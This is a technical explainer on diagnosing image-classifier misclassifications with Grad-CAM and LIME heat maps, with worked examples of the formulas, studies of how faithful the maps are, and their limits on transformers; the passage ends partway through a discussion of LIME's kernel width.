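# Using Grad-CAM and LIME heat maps to diagnose and correct misclassifications in image classifiers

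## Why image classifiers err and what a heat map can show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one or more categories from a fixed list, such as dog breeds or findings on a chest X-ray. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable weights, and an engineer cannot tell from the weights why an answer was wrong. A common substitute is a heat map, which is laid over the image to show how much each region counted towards one class. Attribution methods produce these maps by assigning each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the model's output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, which computes a map from gradients inside the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations),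 which hides parts of the image and records how the output changes.

Engineers use both methods to diagnose misclassifications, in which the class the model chose (the predicted class) differs from the class the image belongs to (the true class). They guess at the cause, then change the data, the training or the model. This practice assumes that the cause of the error lies somewhere in the picture, which is false for several common causes.

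### From image to decision

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a chest X-ray network that follows the usual steps in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* The network, a DenseNet-121, takes an image of 320 by 320 pixels and turns it into 1,024 feature maps, each a 10-by-10 grid of values. A feature map is the output of one channel of a layer, and its values are high where the image contains the pattern that channel responds to. The network averages each grid to a single number. For each class c, it then multiplies the 1,024 averages by that class's weights and adds the products and a constant to get the class score, or logit, z(c). The score has no upper or lower limit.

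A further step converts scores into probabilities. Where exactly one class has to win, networks normally use the softmax function:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all classes j.

Softmax converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the predicted class. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a wrong class can be predicted because its own score is high or because the true class's score is low. Ribeiro and colleagues report that Google's Inception network assigned a photograph containing an acoustic guitar the probabilities 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. The two guitar scores differed by the natural logarithm of 0.32/0.24, or about 0.29, so a shift of slightly more than that in either score could have reversed their order.

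An X-ray can show several findings at once, so the network of Chapagai and colleagues converts each finding's score to a probability separately, using p(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(c))), and flags the finding when that probability exceeds a threshold. The researchers set one threshold per finding, using images held out of training. The distance between the probability and the threshold is the decision margin, a simple measure of confidence.

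Grad-CAM starts from the class score before the softmax, while LIME, in its original form, starts from the probability. A Grad-CAM map for "electric guitar" therefore does not show how high the score for "acoustic guitar" was. Neither method uses the label or the threshold.

### Six causes of a wrong prediction

Much of the evidence on why image classifiers err comes from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its validation set holds 50,000 images with one label each, and some apparent classifier errors are caused by incorrect labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the whole set and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. One image labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so the correct answer "suspension bridge" counts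 as an error.

Wrong labels are more common among the images that classifiers misclassify. Using the new annotations, Guo (2026) found in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 11.1% of labels were wrong overall, compared with 28% among the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassified and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in a group misclassified. An engineer who inspects the images that every classifier gets wrong will therefore mostly be looking at annotators' mistakes.

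A second object in the frame can also cause errors. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of an ox with a barn and a fence. The photograph is labeled only "ox", so the answer "barn" counts as an error. Volkov and colleagues found objects from several classes in 33.3% of the images.

Once reviewers have accounted for problems with the labels, most of the remaining mistakes are confusions between similar classes. Peychev and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a French horn for a cornet. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five reviewers examine all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network made on part of ImageNet. In 298 cases, the network's answer was correct or unclear, or the label was wrong. Of the other 378, 64.0% were confusions between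 similar classes. These proportions describe a very accurate network on everyday photographs, and there is no reason to expect the same mix in a skin-cancer classifier, for example.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a classifier that recognises cows on grassland but fails when a cow stands on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. The token is an artefact, a mark unrelated to the task, and an artefact becomes a shortcut only if the model relies on it. Vasudevan and colleagues attributed 13.8% of the 378 mistakes to misleading associations of this general kind. For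 example, the network labelled an image of a desk, a mouse and a monitor "desktop computer", although the image showed no computer.

Unfamiliar images cause errors too. The same panel found a chinchilla that the network had labeled a hamster. ImageNet has a class for hamsters but none for chinchillas. The network can also misclassify an unusual example of a known class, such as a stove that it labeled a hamper.

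Finally, the threshold may be in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tuned their thresholds on images from the US National Institutes of Health and then applied them at Stanford Hospital, where the sensitivity for edema (the share of real cases that the network flagged) fell from 0.424 to 0.008. The threshold was unsuitable there even though the network still ranked images fairly well, giving a random edema case a higher score than a random image without edema about 83% of the time.

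### Which causes have a location

A misclassification is easiest to diagnose with a heat map when the image contains two objects. If the map for "barn" covers the barn and the map for "ox" covers the ox, the engineer can see that the label was incomplete.

Some shortcuts are easier to locate in an image than others. A metal token has a precise position and grass fills a region, but texture is not confined to one spot. Geirhos and colleagues also describe shortcuts in fine patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in LIME, which works by switching superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) on and off. They note that no choice of superpixels can explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image.

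When two classes look similar, their heat maps will tend to highlight the same object, and the detail that distinguishes them may be too small for the maps to isolate. On a 10-by-10 grid over a 320-pixel image, each cell covers a patch 32 pixels wide. A map can also highlight an unfamiliar object, but it can't show that the object's class is missing from the classifier's list. If the classifier has no chinchilla class, a "hamster" map that covers a chinchilla looks much like one that covers a real hamster.

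A wrong label or a badly placed threshold does not correspond to any region of the image. Correcting the label or moving the threshold does not change the Grad-CAM map for any class.

Missed findings pose a different problem for heat maps. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM maps showed no relevant activation on cancers that the network had confidently classified as normal. A map of positive evidence cannot mark a tumour that the network did not respond to.

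### From error to repair

Diagnosis starts with grouping the errors, for example by the pair of classes confused or by image source, because a single odd image can fit almost any explanation. Peychev and colleagues automated part of this step for 962 ImageNet models. Their program first removes errors caused by overlapping class definitions or missing labels. It then checks for confusions between similar classes, objects outside the class list, unusual specimens and misleading associations, and assigns each error the least severe explanation that fits. Manual diagnosis can follow the same order, because an error caused by an incomplete label requires no change to the model.

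For the errors that remain, the engineer draws maps for both the predicted and the true class in order to compare them. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for the mistakes of VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, using a sharper variant of Grad-CAM called Guided Grad-CAM. They concluded that some of the failures came from ambiguities in ImageNet itself.

The engineer should next compare the maps of errors with maps of correct predictions from the same classes. Suppose the map for a misclassified animal highlights the grass. If the maps for correctly classified cows also highlight the grass, the network may rely on grass in both cases and go wrong whenever the grass is missing or another animal stands on it. If only the maps of errors highlight grass, the engineer should look for something peculiar to those images. Without this comparison, the engineer can easily mistake a pattern common to all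 of the model's predictions for a sign of an error.

The engineer can now state a falsifiable hypothesis about the cause, such as "the network predicts 'desktop computer' because of the monitor and the mouse". To check it with an intervention test, the engineer changes or removes the highlighted region and observes whether the prediction changes. The reasoning is that a part of the input was necessary if removing it significantly affects the prediction, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) says of methods that mask parts of the input.

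A grey rectangle is unlike the images the network was trained on and can change the prediction by itself, so the engineer should also cover a region of the same size elsewhere, or fill the gap with plausible background. Covering the mouse may change nothing if the monitor alone is enough to produce the same prediction, so a negative result doesn't rule out the mouse as a cause. The engineer can also add the suspected cause to images that lack it and see whether the same error appears. A switch to the true class is stronger evidence than a fall in the predicted class's score, because the engineer wants to explain why the network chose the wrong class.

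How to fix an error depends on its cause. Wrong labels need correcting. Chapagai and colleagues recommend re-tuning thresholds that fail at a new hospital on a local sample, which leaves the network unchanged. A network that has learned a shortcut usually needs different training data or a different training procedure.

The re-test then has to use images in which the suspected cause is absent or reversed. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that learned to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, the number of white pixels, or position would therefore fit those images equally well. A test set with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network uses, and the network scored well on one. When the researchers changed the positions,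 its performance dropped to random guessing. Similarly, Selvaraju and colleagues found a network that distinguished nurses from doctors by face and hairstyle, so its re-test needs images of male nurses and female doctors.

### Four claims about a heat map

People who show a heat map next to an error may be claiming that the map marks the object, that it marks what the model used, that the marked region caused the error, or that seeing the map helps someone repair the model. These claims are easily confused, as the guitar photograph shows. LIME highlighted the fretboard for "electric guitar", and Ribeiro and colleagues took this as insight into why the network had chosen the wrong guitar. The fretboard is part of the object and may well have raised the probability of "electric guitar", but that doesn't establish that it caused the mistake. One could settle this by covering the fretboard alone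 and checking whether "acoustic guitar" then came first.

Evidence for the claim about the object comes from comparing maps with outlines that people have drawn. On 520 findings in the Stanford X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues found that the peak of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists marking the same findings. These figures measure whether a map is plausible (it highlights what a person would expect), not whether it is faithful (it correctly reports what the output depends on). If a network relies on a metal token, a faithful map will highlight the token instead of the lesion and fail the overlap test. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) warns that maps can be insensitive to the model's parameters and suggests checking their overlap with expert lesion masks, but a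 map that did not depend on the model at all could still pass that check.

Testing whether a heat map is faithful must involve the model itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends randomising the network's weights to see whether the map changes, and deleting or inserting the highlighted pixels to see whether the model's confidence changes. Randomisation can expose a bad map, but if the map changes, that shows only that it depends on the weights in some way. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting score changes with Grad-CAM's maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. This was higher than the 0.168 of an earlier gradient method, but still weak. Planting artefacts in images offers a firmer check because researchers then control what the model could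 have learned.

Showing that a region caused an error requires intervention tests on enough of the misclassified images to represent the group. A faithful heat map is not enough, because the model may use the same region when it classifies an image correctly.

Testing whether heat maps help people repair image classifiers requires comparing people who use the maps with people who don't, then testing the repaired models on new images. Selvaraju and colleagues asked crowd workers to name the class that a map displayed and to judge which of two networks was more reliable, but neither task involved repairing a model. Ribeiro and colleagues did have crowd workers improve a classifier by deleting words that LIME had highlighted, but it was a text classifier. Without a comparison group, a team that fixes an image model after looking at heat maps has evidence that the fix worked, but doesn't know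 whether looking at the misclassified images alone would have led to the same fix.

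## How Grad-CAM computes its map and what the formula rules out

Grad-CAM computes its map from one class score and the feature maps of one layer, and a small example can be worked by hand. In many common networks, the calculation divides the class score exactly among the cells of that layer's grid, so it is possible to work out which causes of an error a map can reveal.

### The calculation

The engineer first chooses a layer and a class c, which can be any of the classifier's classes, including one the network did not predict. The usual layer is the last convolutional one. Convolutional layers pass small filters across the image, or across the previous layer's feature maps, so their output keeps the image's layout. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to object parts, whereas the fully connected layers that follow in some networks no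 longer keep positions separate.

The software then computes gradients. The gradient ∂z(c)/∂A(k, i, j) is the rate at which the class score z(c) changes when the value of feature map k at row i and column j rises slightly. Averaging the gradients over all N cells of the grid gives one weight per channel:

α(k, c) = (1/N) Σ ∂z(c)/∂A(k, i, j), with the sum running over all rows i and columns j.

The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

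map(c, i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k, c) × A(k, i, j)), with the sum running over all channels k.

Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between cells, and usually divides by the largest value so that the colour scale runs from 0 to 1. The whole process takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that this is about a tenth of the computation needed by methods that cover one patch of the image at a time.

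Grad-CAM's developers dropped the negative values because, they argued, these probably belong to other classes in the picture. To test this and other choices, they drew a box around the largest highlighted area and compared it with the box that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the object. Keeping the negative values raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%. Taking the largest gradient in each channel instead of the average made almost no difference (59.96%). These tests measure how closely the highlighted area matches the object, but an engineer who wants to know why the true class scored lower than the predicted one may need the negative values.

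### Why the map adds up to the score

Many networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, feed the averages of their feature maps to one linear layer. With weights w(k, c) and a constant b(c) called the bias, the class score is

z(c) = b(c) + Σ w(k, c) × (1/N) Σ A(k, i, j),

where the first sum runs over channels and the second over cells. The order of the two sums does not matter. Adding up the channels within each cell first gives a grid M(c, i, j) = Σ w(k, c) × A(k, i, j), and the equation becomes

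Σ M(c, i, j) = N × (z(c) − b(c)).

The grid M is the class activation map (CAM), which comes from an older method that works only for networks of this type. Before the negatives are dropped, the average of its cells equals the score minus the bias.

Grad-CAM gives the same picture. Raising one value in feature map k raises the channel's average by 1/N as much, so the gradient is w(k, c)/N in every cell. Averaging these equal gradients gives a channel weight of w(k, c)/N, so Grad-CAM's grid is M divided by N, which sums to z(c) − b(c). The factor of 1/N disappears when the software rescales the colours. Chapagai and colleagues checked the agreement on eight chest X-rays. After correcting for the factor, they found that the maps differed by at most about 0.000015, on maps that peaked at 31.25.

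For these networks, the map at the last layer shows exactly where the score came from. Chapagai and colleagues conclude from the same equation that the map provides no independent evidence about whether the prediction is right, because it rearranges evidence that the score already summarises.

### A husky called a wolf

An invented network with two channels and a 2-by-2 grid shows how this works for a misclassification. Channel 1 responds to snow and has the value 4 in the top-left cell. Channel 2 responds to the animal and has the value 2 in the bottom-right cell. All other values are 0. The channel weights are (1, 0.5) for "wolf" and (0, 1.2) for "husky", with no bias.

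The channel averages are 1 and 0.5. The wolf score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the husky score is 0 × 1 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The network classifies the husky as a wolf, with a softmax probability of about 0.66. The table gives each cell's contribution, leaving out the factor 1/N.

| | Snow cell | Animal cell | Sum | Score (sum ÷ 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf map | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Husky map | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
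| Wolf minus husky | +4 | −1.4 | 2.6 | 0.65 |

The last row shows that the error came from the snow cell, which favoured "wolf" by 4, while the animal cell favoured "husky" by only 1.4. Setting the snow cell to zero leaves scores of 0.25 for "wolf" and 0.6 for "husky", so the prediction changes to "husky", the correct class.

Standard software scales each map to its own maximum before displaying it, which turns the wolf map into 1 and 0.25 and the husky map into 0 and 1. Both maps then have one cell in the brightest colour, and the pair does not show that "wolf" won or by how much. Subtracting the scaled maps would give +1 and −0.75, which exaggerates the animal cell's share. To compare two classes, the engineer has to subtract the raw maps and then use a single colour scale.

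The map of the predicted class is not enough to identify the cause either. Suppose the husky weights were (1, 0.2) instead. The husky score would be 1.1, and the network would still predict "wolf". The wolf map would be the same as before, with the snow four times as strong as the animal. But the snow would now add 4 to both the wolf and husky maps, so the difference of 0.6 between them would come entirely from the animal cell. Zeroing the snow would leave a wolf score of 0.25 and a husky score of 0.1, and the prediction would remain "wolf". An engineer who removed images of wolves in snow from the training data because of the wolf map would be treating the wrong cause.

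Dropping the negatives also hides evidence against a class, which can cause a misclassification. With husky weights of (−0.5, 1.2), snow counts against "husky", and the raw husky map is −2 in the snow cell and 2.4 in the animal cell. Grad-CAM replaces the −2 with zero and draws the same husky map as in the original example, although the husky score has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. Selvaraju and colleagues offer a variant that recovers this information by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging. Its map highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class, which here would be the snow.

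No version of the map includes the bias. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) points out that the bias is the same for every image and drops out of the gradient. Adding a bias of 0.5 to the original wolf score changes neither map, but the network then answers "wolf" by 0.75 to 0.6 even with the snow cell at zero. For a pooled network, the difference map therefore accounts for the gap between two scores minus the gap between their biases.

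Zeroing a cell also differs from painting out the snow in the photograph. Both channels are computed from several earlier layers, so new pixels in one corner could change the animal channel too. The arithmetic gives a precise hypothesis, which still has to be tested by editing the image.

### When position matters

Averaging the gradients loses no information in a pooled network, because they are equal in every cell of a feature map. Other networks flatten the feature maps into one list and give each position its own weight, so the same pattern can raise the score in one place and lower it in another.

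If one channel has the value 2 in each of two cells, with gradients of 3 and −1, the average gradient is 1. Grad-CAM therefore assigns 2 to both cells and colours them alike, although the second cell lowers the score. If the second value is 4 instead, with the same gradients, Grad-CAM marks the cell that lowers the score twice as strongly as the one that raises it.

Draelos and Carin identified this fault and proposed HiResCAM, which skips the averaging. It multiplies each value by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

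HiRes(c, i, j) = Σ ∂z(c)/∂A(k, i, j) × A(k, i, j).

For the first pair of cells this gives 6 and −2. If a single linear layer follows the feature maps, the gradients are that layer's weights, and the products are the terms the network adds up to get the score. Draelos and Carin's proof that HiResCAM is faithful uses this identity. For pooled networks, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM all give the same map at the last layer. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to be faithful.

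To measure the difference in practice, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in a linear layer without pooling, then compared the maps on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs in 20 classes. Grad-CAM's average distance from the correct map ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's was always 0, as the proof guarantees. Grad-CAM's non-zero distances show that the averaging changes the map in trained networks, not only in contrived examples.

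Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced which. For most classes, they judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers named Grad-CAM as more focused and 13% named HiResCAM. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects. On these networks, Grad-CAM was less faithful but produced more plausible maps, so an engineer choosing by eye would tend to pick it over the more faithful HiResCAM.

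This can lead to a false diagnosis of the network's behavior. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Someone with only the Grad-CAM maps might conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. These are selected examples, and the network is described in their companion paper, *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021). They extended Grad-CAM to three dimensions by averaging the gradients over depth as well as height and width, so each average blurs together more positions.

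### Highlights where the network is blind

A stricter test is to build a network that cannot use part of the image and check whether the map stays dark there. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) did this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, first in theory and then with a trained model.

The theoretical part concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a step that keeps the maximum of each small block of cells, and one linear layer. The researchers set all the weights attached to the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so this half has no effect on the score. They drew the filters and the remaining weights at random, as engineers do before training. They proved that, with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell in the unused half is at least a positive amount that grows with the number of filters and with the brightness of the image patch beneath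 the cell.

This happens because Grad-CAM computes a single weight per channel from the cells that affect the output, then applies it to the whole feature map, including the cells that don't. But a positive expected value is a fairly weak result for an untrained network. With random weights, the total in a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, so replacing the negatives with zero is enough to make the average positive. The researchers name the restriction to untrained networks as the theorem's main limitation.

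Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence. They trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet after permanently cutting the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps. The cells above the cut still drew on pixels from further down, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, had no influence. The network remained usable, with its top prediction correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the cut.

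The researchers made 200 test images, each containing two animals of the same kind, one of them in the blind strip. They made 100 by joining two photographs and the other 100 with an image generator. They scored each map of the predicted class by dividing its strength in the blind strip by its strength over the whole image, measuring strength as the square root of the summed squares of the map's values. A perfect map would score 0%, and one with the same value everywhere would score about 49%.

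Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. Five related methods scored between 18.5% and 32.7%. The method from *Eigen-CAM* (2020), which extracts the main pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class, scored worst, at 51.7% and 55.8%. Grad-CAM thus did much better than a uniform map would, but it still highlighted animals that could not have affected the answer. Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomisation test despite this fault, so the test does not reliably catch it.

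HiResCAM scored 0% on both sets, but it has the opposite error of leaving pixels blank that do affect the score. Its gradients are zero in all 9 disconnected rows, so the enlarged map is blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% has no influence. The other blank pixels affect the score through cells higher up. A blank area in a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that those pixels had no effect.

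These numbers apply only narrowly because they come from a masked network, and few real networks ignore a whole band of the picture. In pooled networks, every cell of a channel has the same weight, so this fault can't arise at the last layer. The result matters most for VGG-16 and other networks with large fully connected layers, which many early Grad-CAM demonstrations used.

### The airliner image

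In one of these demonstrations, Selvaraju and colleagues added adversarial noise, meaning pixel changes too small to notice but calculated to fool a network, to a photograph of a cat and a dog. VGG-16 then labelled the picture "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, dropped from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" was below 10⁻¹⁶. Yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat. The researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

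The invented wolf network shows why such maps are possible. If we add a third class, "airliner", with a score of 40, the wolf probability falls from 0.66 to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The wolf map does not change, because Grad-CAM uses the wolf score before the softmax and scales the result to its own maximum. In the real image, the reported probabilities imply that the airliner score exceeded the tiger-cat score by about 37 and the boxer score by about 46, but the cat and dog maps show neither gap.

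The two maps therefore show where the network's evidence for "tiger cat" and "boxer" was, given that it had some. They do not explain why the network answered "airliner". The added noise caused that answer, and the 2016 version of the paper has no "airliner" map that might have shown where the noise took effect. Even such a map might not have helped, because adversarial noise can be spread over the whole picture and doesn't form an object that a map could highlight. An engineer looking only at the two good maps could easily conclude that the network had classified the image correctly.

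Later work also casts doubt on the claim of robustness. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) compared the maps of ordinary test images with those of attacked copies on five networks, including VGG-16. The highlighted region shifted consistently in all five. *Eigen-CAM* shows two images in which an attack on VGG-16 altered the Grad-CAM maps but left Eigen-CAM's own class-independent maps almost identical. The paper attributes this to the noise mainly affecting the fully connected layers at the end of the network. That would fit the airliner image, where the feature maps evidently still contained a cat and a dog, but two images are weak evidence. Such a comparison also needs to keep the class fixed, as Selvaraju and colleagues did. If each map is instead drawn for the class the network predicts, the highlighted region may move simply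 because the prediction has changed.

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) searched for pixel changes that would raise the score of a chosen class in a network trained to resist attacks. These changes often did not line up with the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted. The paper attributes the mismatch to Grad-CAM's use of gradients, which describe how the score responds to very small changes and can be a poor guide to larger ones. In one case the changes suggested that the network had failed to recognise a tabby cat because its stripes and whiskers had too little contrast, which a Grad-CAM map could not have shown even if it had highlighted the cat.

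### Choosing the layer and reading a coarse grid

Selvaraju and colleagues found that in VGG-16 and AlexNet, another early ImageNet network, Grad-CAM maps located the object less well the closer the layer was to the input. Earlier layers usually have finer grids, which makes them appealing when the suspected cause is small, but their channels respond to local features such as edges, which occur all over a picture and in many classes. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the network reduces the size of its grid.

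Grad-CAM's map also doesn't exactly account for the score when it is computed at an earlier layer. The network applies more filters, and sets negative values to zero, between an early feature map and the score, so the gradients differ from cell to cell and averaging them distorts the map even in a pooled network. HiResCAM's guarantee likewise covers only the last convolutional layer. An engineer comparing maps of errors with maps of correct predictions should take them all from the same layer, because otherwise the differences may be due to the layer.

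VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14-by-14 grid, and each cell corresponds to a patch of the image 16 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues report that their maps missed bicycles, and suggest that the frames were too thin for this grid. Enlarging the map produces smooth contours but adds no detail, so a highlight that seems to follow the edge of an ear gets its shape from interpolation between a few numbers.

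Each cell also depends on much more of the image than the patch it covers. In the masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the five connected rows of cells lie over the top 80 pixel rows of the image, but pixels as far down as row 170 could influence them. A highlight on the snow beside an animal may therefore partly reflect the animal. Before concluding that the background caused the error, the engineer should replace the background and leave the animal untouched, then replace the animal and leave the background untouched.

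### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, but many recent classifiers are vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In a series of blocks, the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Some transformers add an extra token, the class token, and compute the class scores from it alone.

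In a vision transformer, the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token after the last block's attention step, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map drawn there would be empty. Chapagai and colleagues therefore applied Grad-CAM to the patch tokens just before that step in their transformer, ViT-B/16. The transformer's grid of 20 by 20 patches is twice as fine in each direction as their DenseNet's grid. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same point in the last block of DINOv2, another transformer, for both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

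The finer grid did not make the maps more accurate. Across the 520 Stanford findings, the transformer's maps peaked inside the radiologists' outline in 38.1% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the DenseNet. Among only the findings that each network flagged, the figures were 15.1% and 68.7%. Chapagai and colleagues suspected that the transformer's low figures were due to Grad-CAM, though the transformer may have used other parts of the image. They based this on how strongly each method's maps concentrated on the chest. On that measure, Grad-CAM correlated only weakly with LIME and with SHAP, a third attribution method (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP correlated better with each other (0.51 to 0.62).

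Two methods can agree without either being faithful, and Grad-CAM's formula gives reasons to distrust it here. This transformer has no pooling step, so the values in its Grad-CAM map do not add up to the score. Attention can also give the same pattern a different influence in each patch, and Grad-CAM hides these differences by averaging the gradients. HiResCAM avoids the averaging, but its proof of faithfulness does not extend to transformers. The DINOv2 evaluation measured overlap with annotated lesions only on 49 diseased eyes that the model had classified correctly, so it can't show how useful either method is for diagnosing errors.

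## How LIME computes its map and where its answers vary

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, and the engineer doesn't have to choose a layer. But changing one of LIME's settings or its random seed can change which regions the map highlights.

### From superpixels to weights

LIME first cuts the image into superpixels. The standard software does this with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels close in both position and colour. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) counted an average of about 60 superpixels per picture in a set of everyday photographs.

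The program then makes altered copies of the image, 1,000 by default. For each copy it randomly generates a mask z, a list that marks each superpixel as visible (1) or hidden (0). The standard software hides each superpixel with a probability of one half and replaces its pixels with their average colour. In the original version, Ribeiro and colleagues painted the hidden superpixels grey and chose at random how many to leave visible. For each copy, the network returns f(z), the probability of the class under study.

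Copies that resemble the original count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues give each copy the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²),

where D(z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The standard software works out the distance from the mask alone. If h is the share of superpixels that are hidden, the weight is

π(z) = exp(−(1 − √(1 − h))² / (2ν²)),

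with a default width ν of 0.25. A copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.98, one with half of them hidden gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden gets 0.02.

LIME then approximates the network with a linear model, which starts from a constant and adds one weight for each visible superpixel:

g(z) = w(0) + Σ w(j) × z(j), with the sum running over all superpixels j.

It picks the weights that make the following loss as small as possible:

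loss = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with the sum running over all copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the model to K superpixels. They select these with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then fit the selected superpixels' weights by least squares. For the guitar photograph, K was 10. The standard software instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks the weights slightly but doesn't remove any. The map highlights the superpixels with the largest positive weights, usually five, and can show negative ones in another colour.

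Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's weights are linear in the model's output, apart from sampling noise and a small effect of the ridge penalty. An engineer diagnosing a misclassification can therefore subtract the raw weights for the true class from those for the predicted class, using the same masks for both, to get the map LIME would produce for the difference between the two probabilities. The subtraction isn't exact if Lasso has selected different superpixels for the two classes.

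### Snow and dog

Suppose a classifier chooses between "wolf" and "husky", and a photograph of a husky in snow is divided into two superpixels, the snow and the dog. The wolf probability is 0.9 when both are visible and 0.2 otherwise. If LIME weights all four possible masks equally, the best linear fit has a weight of 0.35 for each superpixel and a constant of 0.025.

| Visible | Wolf probability | LIME's fitted value | Error of the fit |
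|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and dog | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.175 |
| Snow only | 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.175 |
| Dog only | 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.175 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.175 |

Snow has no effect on the wolf probability when no dog is visible, but an engineer reading these weights would conclude that it adds 0.35 whether or not a dog is visible. The engineer might then add empty snowy landscapes to the training data, although the network already gives them a low wolf probability. Photographs of huskies in snow would address the fault.

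The weights also underestimate the effect of covering the snow. Subtracting 0.35 from 0.9 leaves 0.55, which suggests the answer would still be "wolf". The true figure is 0.2, so the answer changes to "husky".

R-squared measures how well the linear model fits the network, which the LIME map doesn't show. It is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the linear model accounts for. Here the squared errors add up to 0.1225 and the squared deviations from the mean output to 0.3675, so R-squared is two thirds. A different network whose probabilities equaled the fitted values in the table would have the same map but an R-squared of 1, and in that network snow and dog would act independently. The engineer needs R-squared to tell the two networks apart. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear around the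 image, and they suggest estimating the faithfulness on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

### The kernel width

The software's default kernel gives a different answer for the same four masks. It assigns a weight of 1 to the full image, 0.50 to each copy with one superpixel hidden, and only 0.0003 to the copy with both hidden, so the last row of the table barely affects the fit. Snow and dog each get a fitted weight of about 0.70, the constant is about −0.50, and R-squared exceeds 0.99. The fitted weights correctly predict the probability when the engineer covers either region alone, but with both covered they predict −0.50, which is impossible. A high R-squared therefore shows only that the model fits the kind of copy that dominates the fit.

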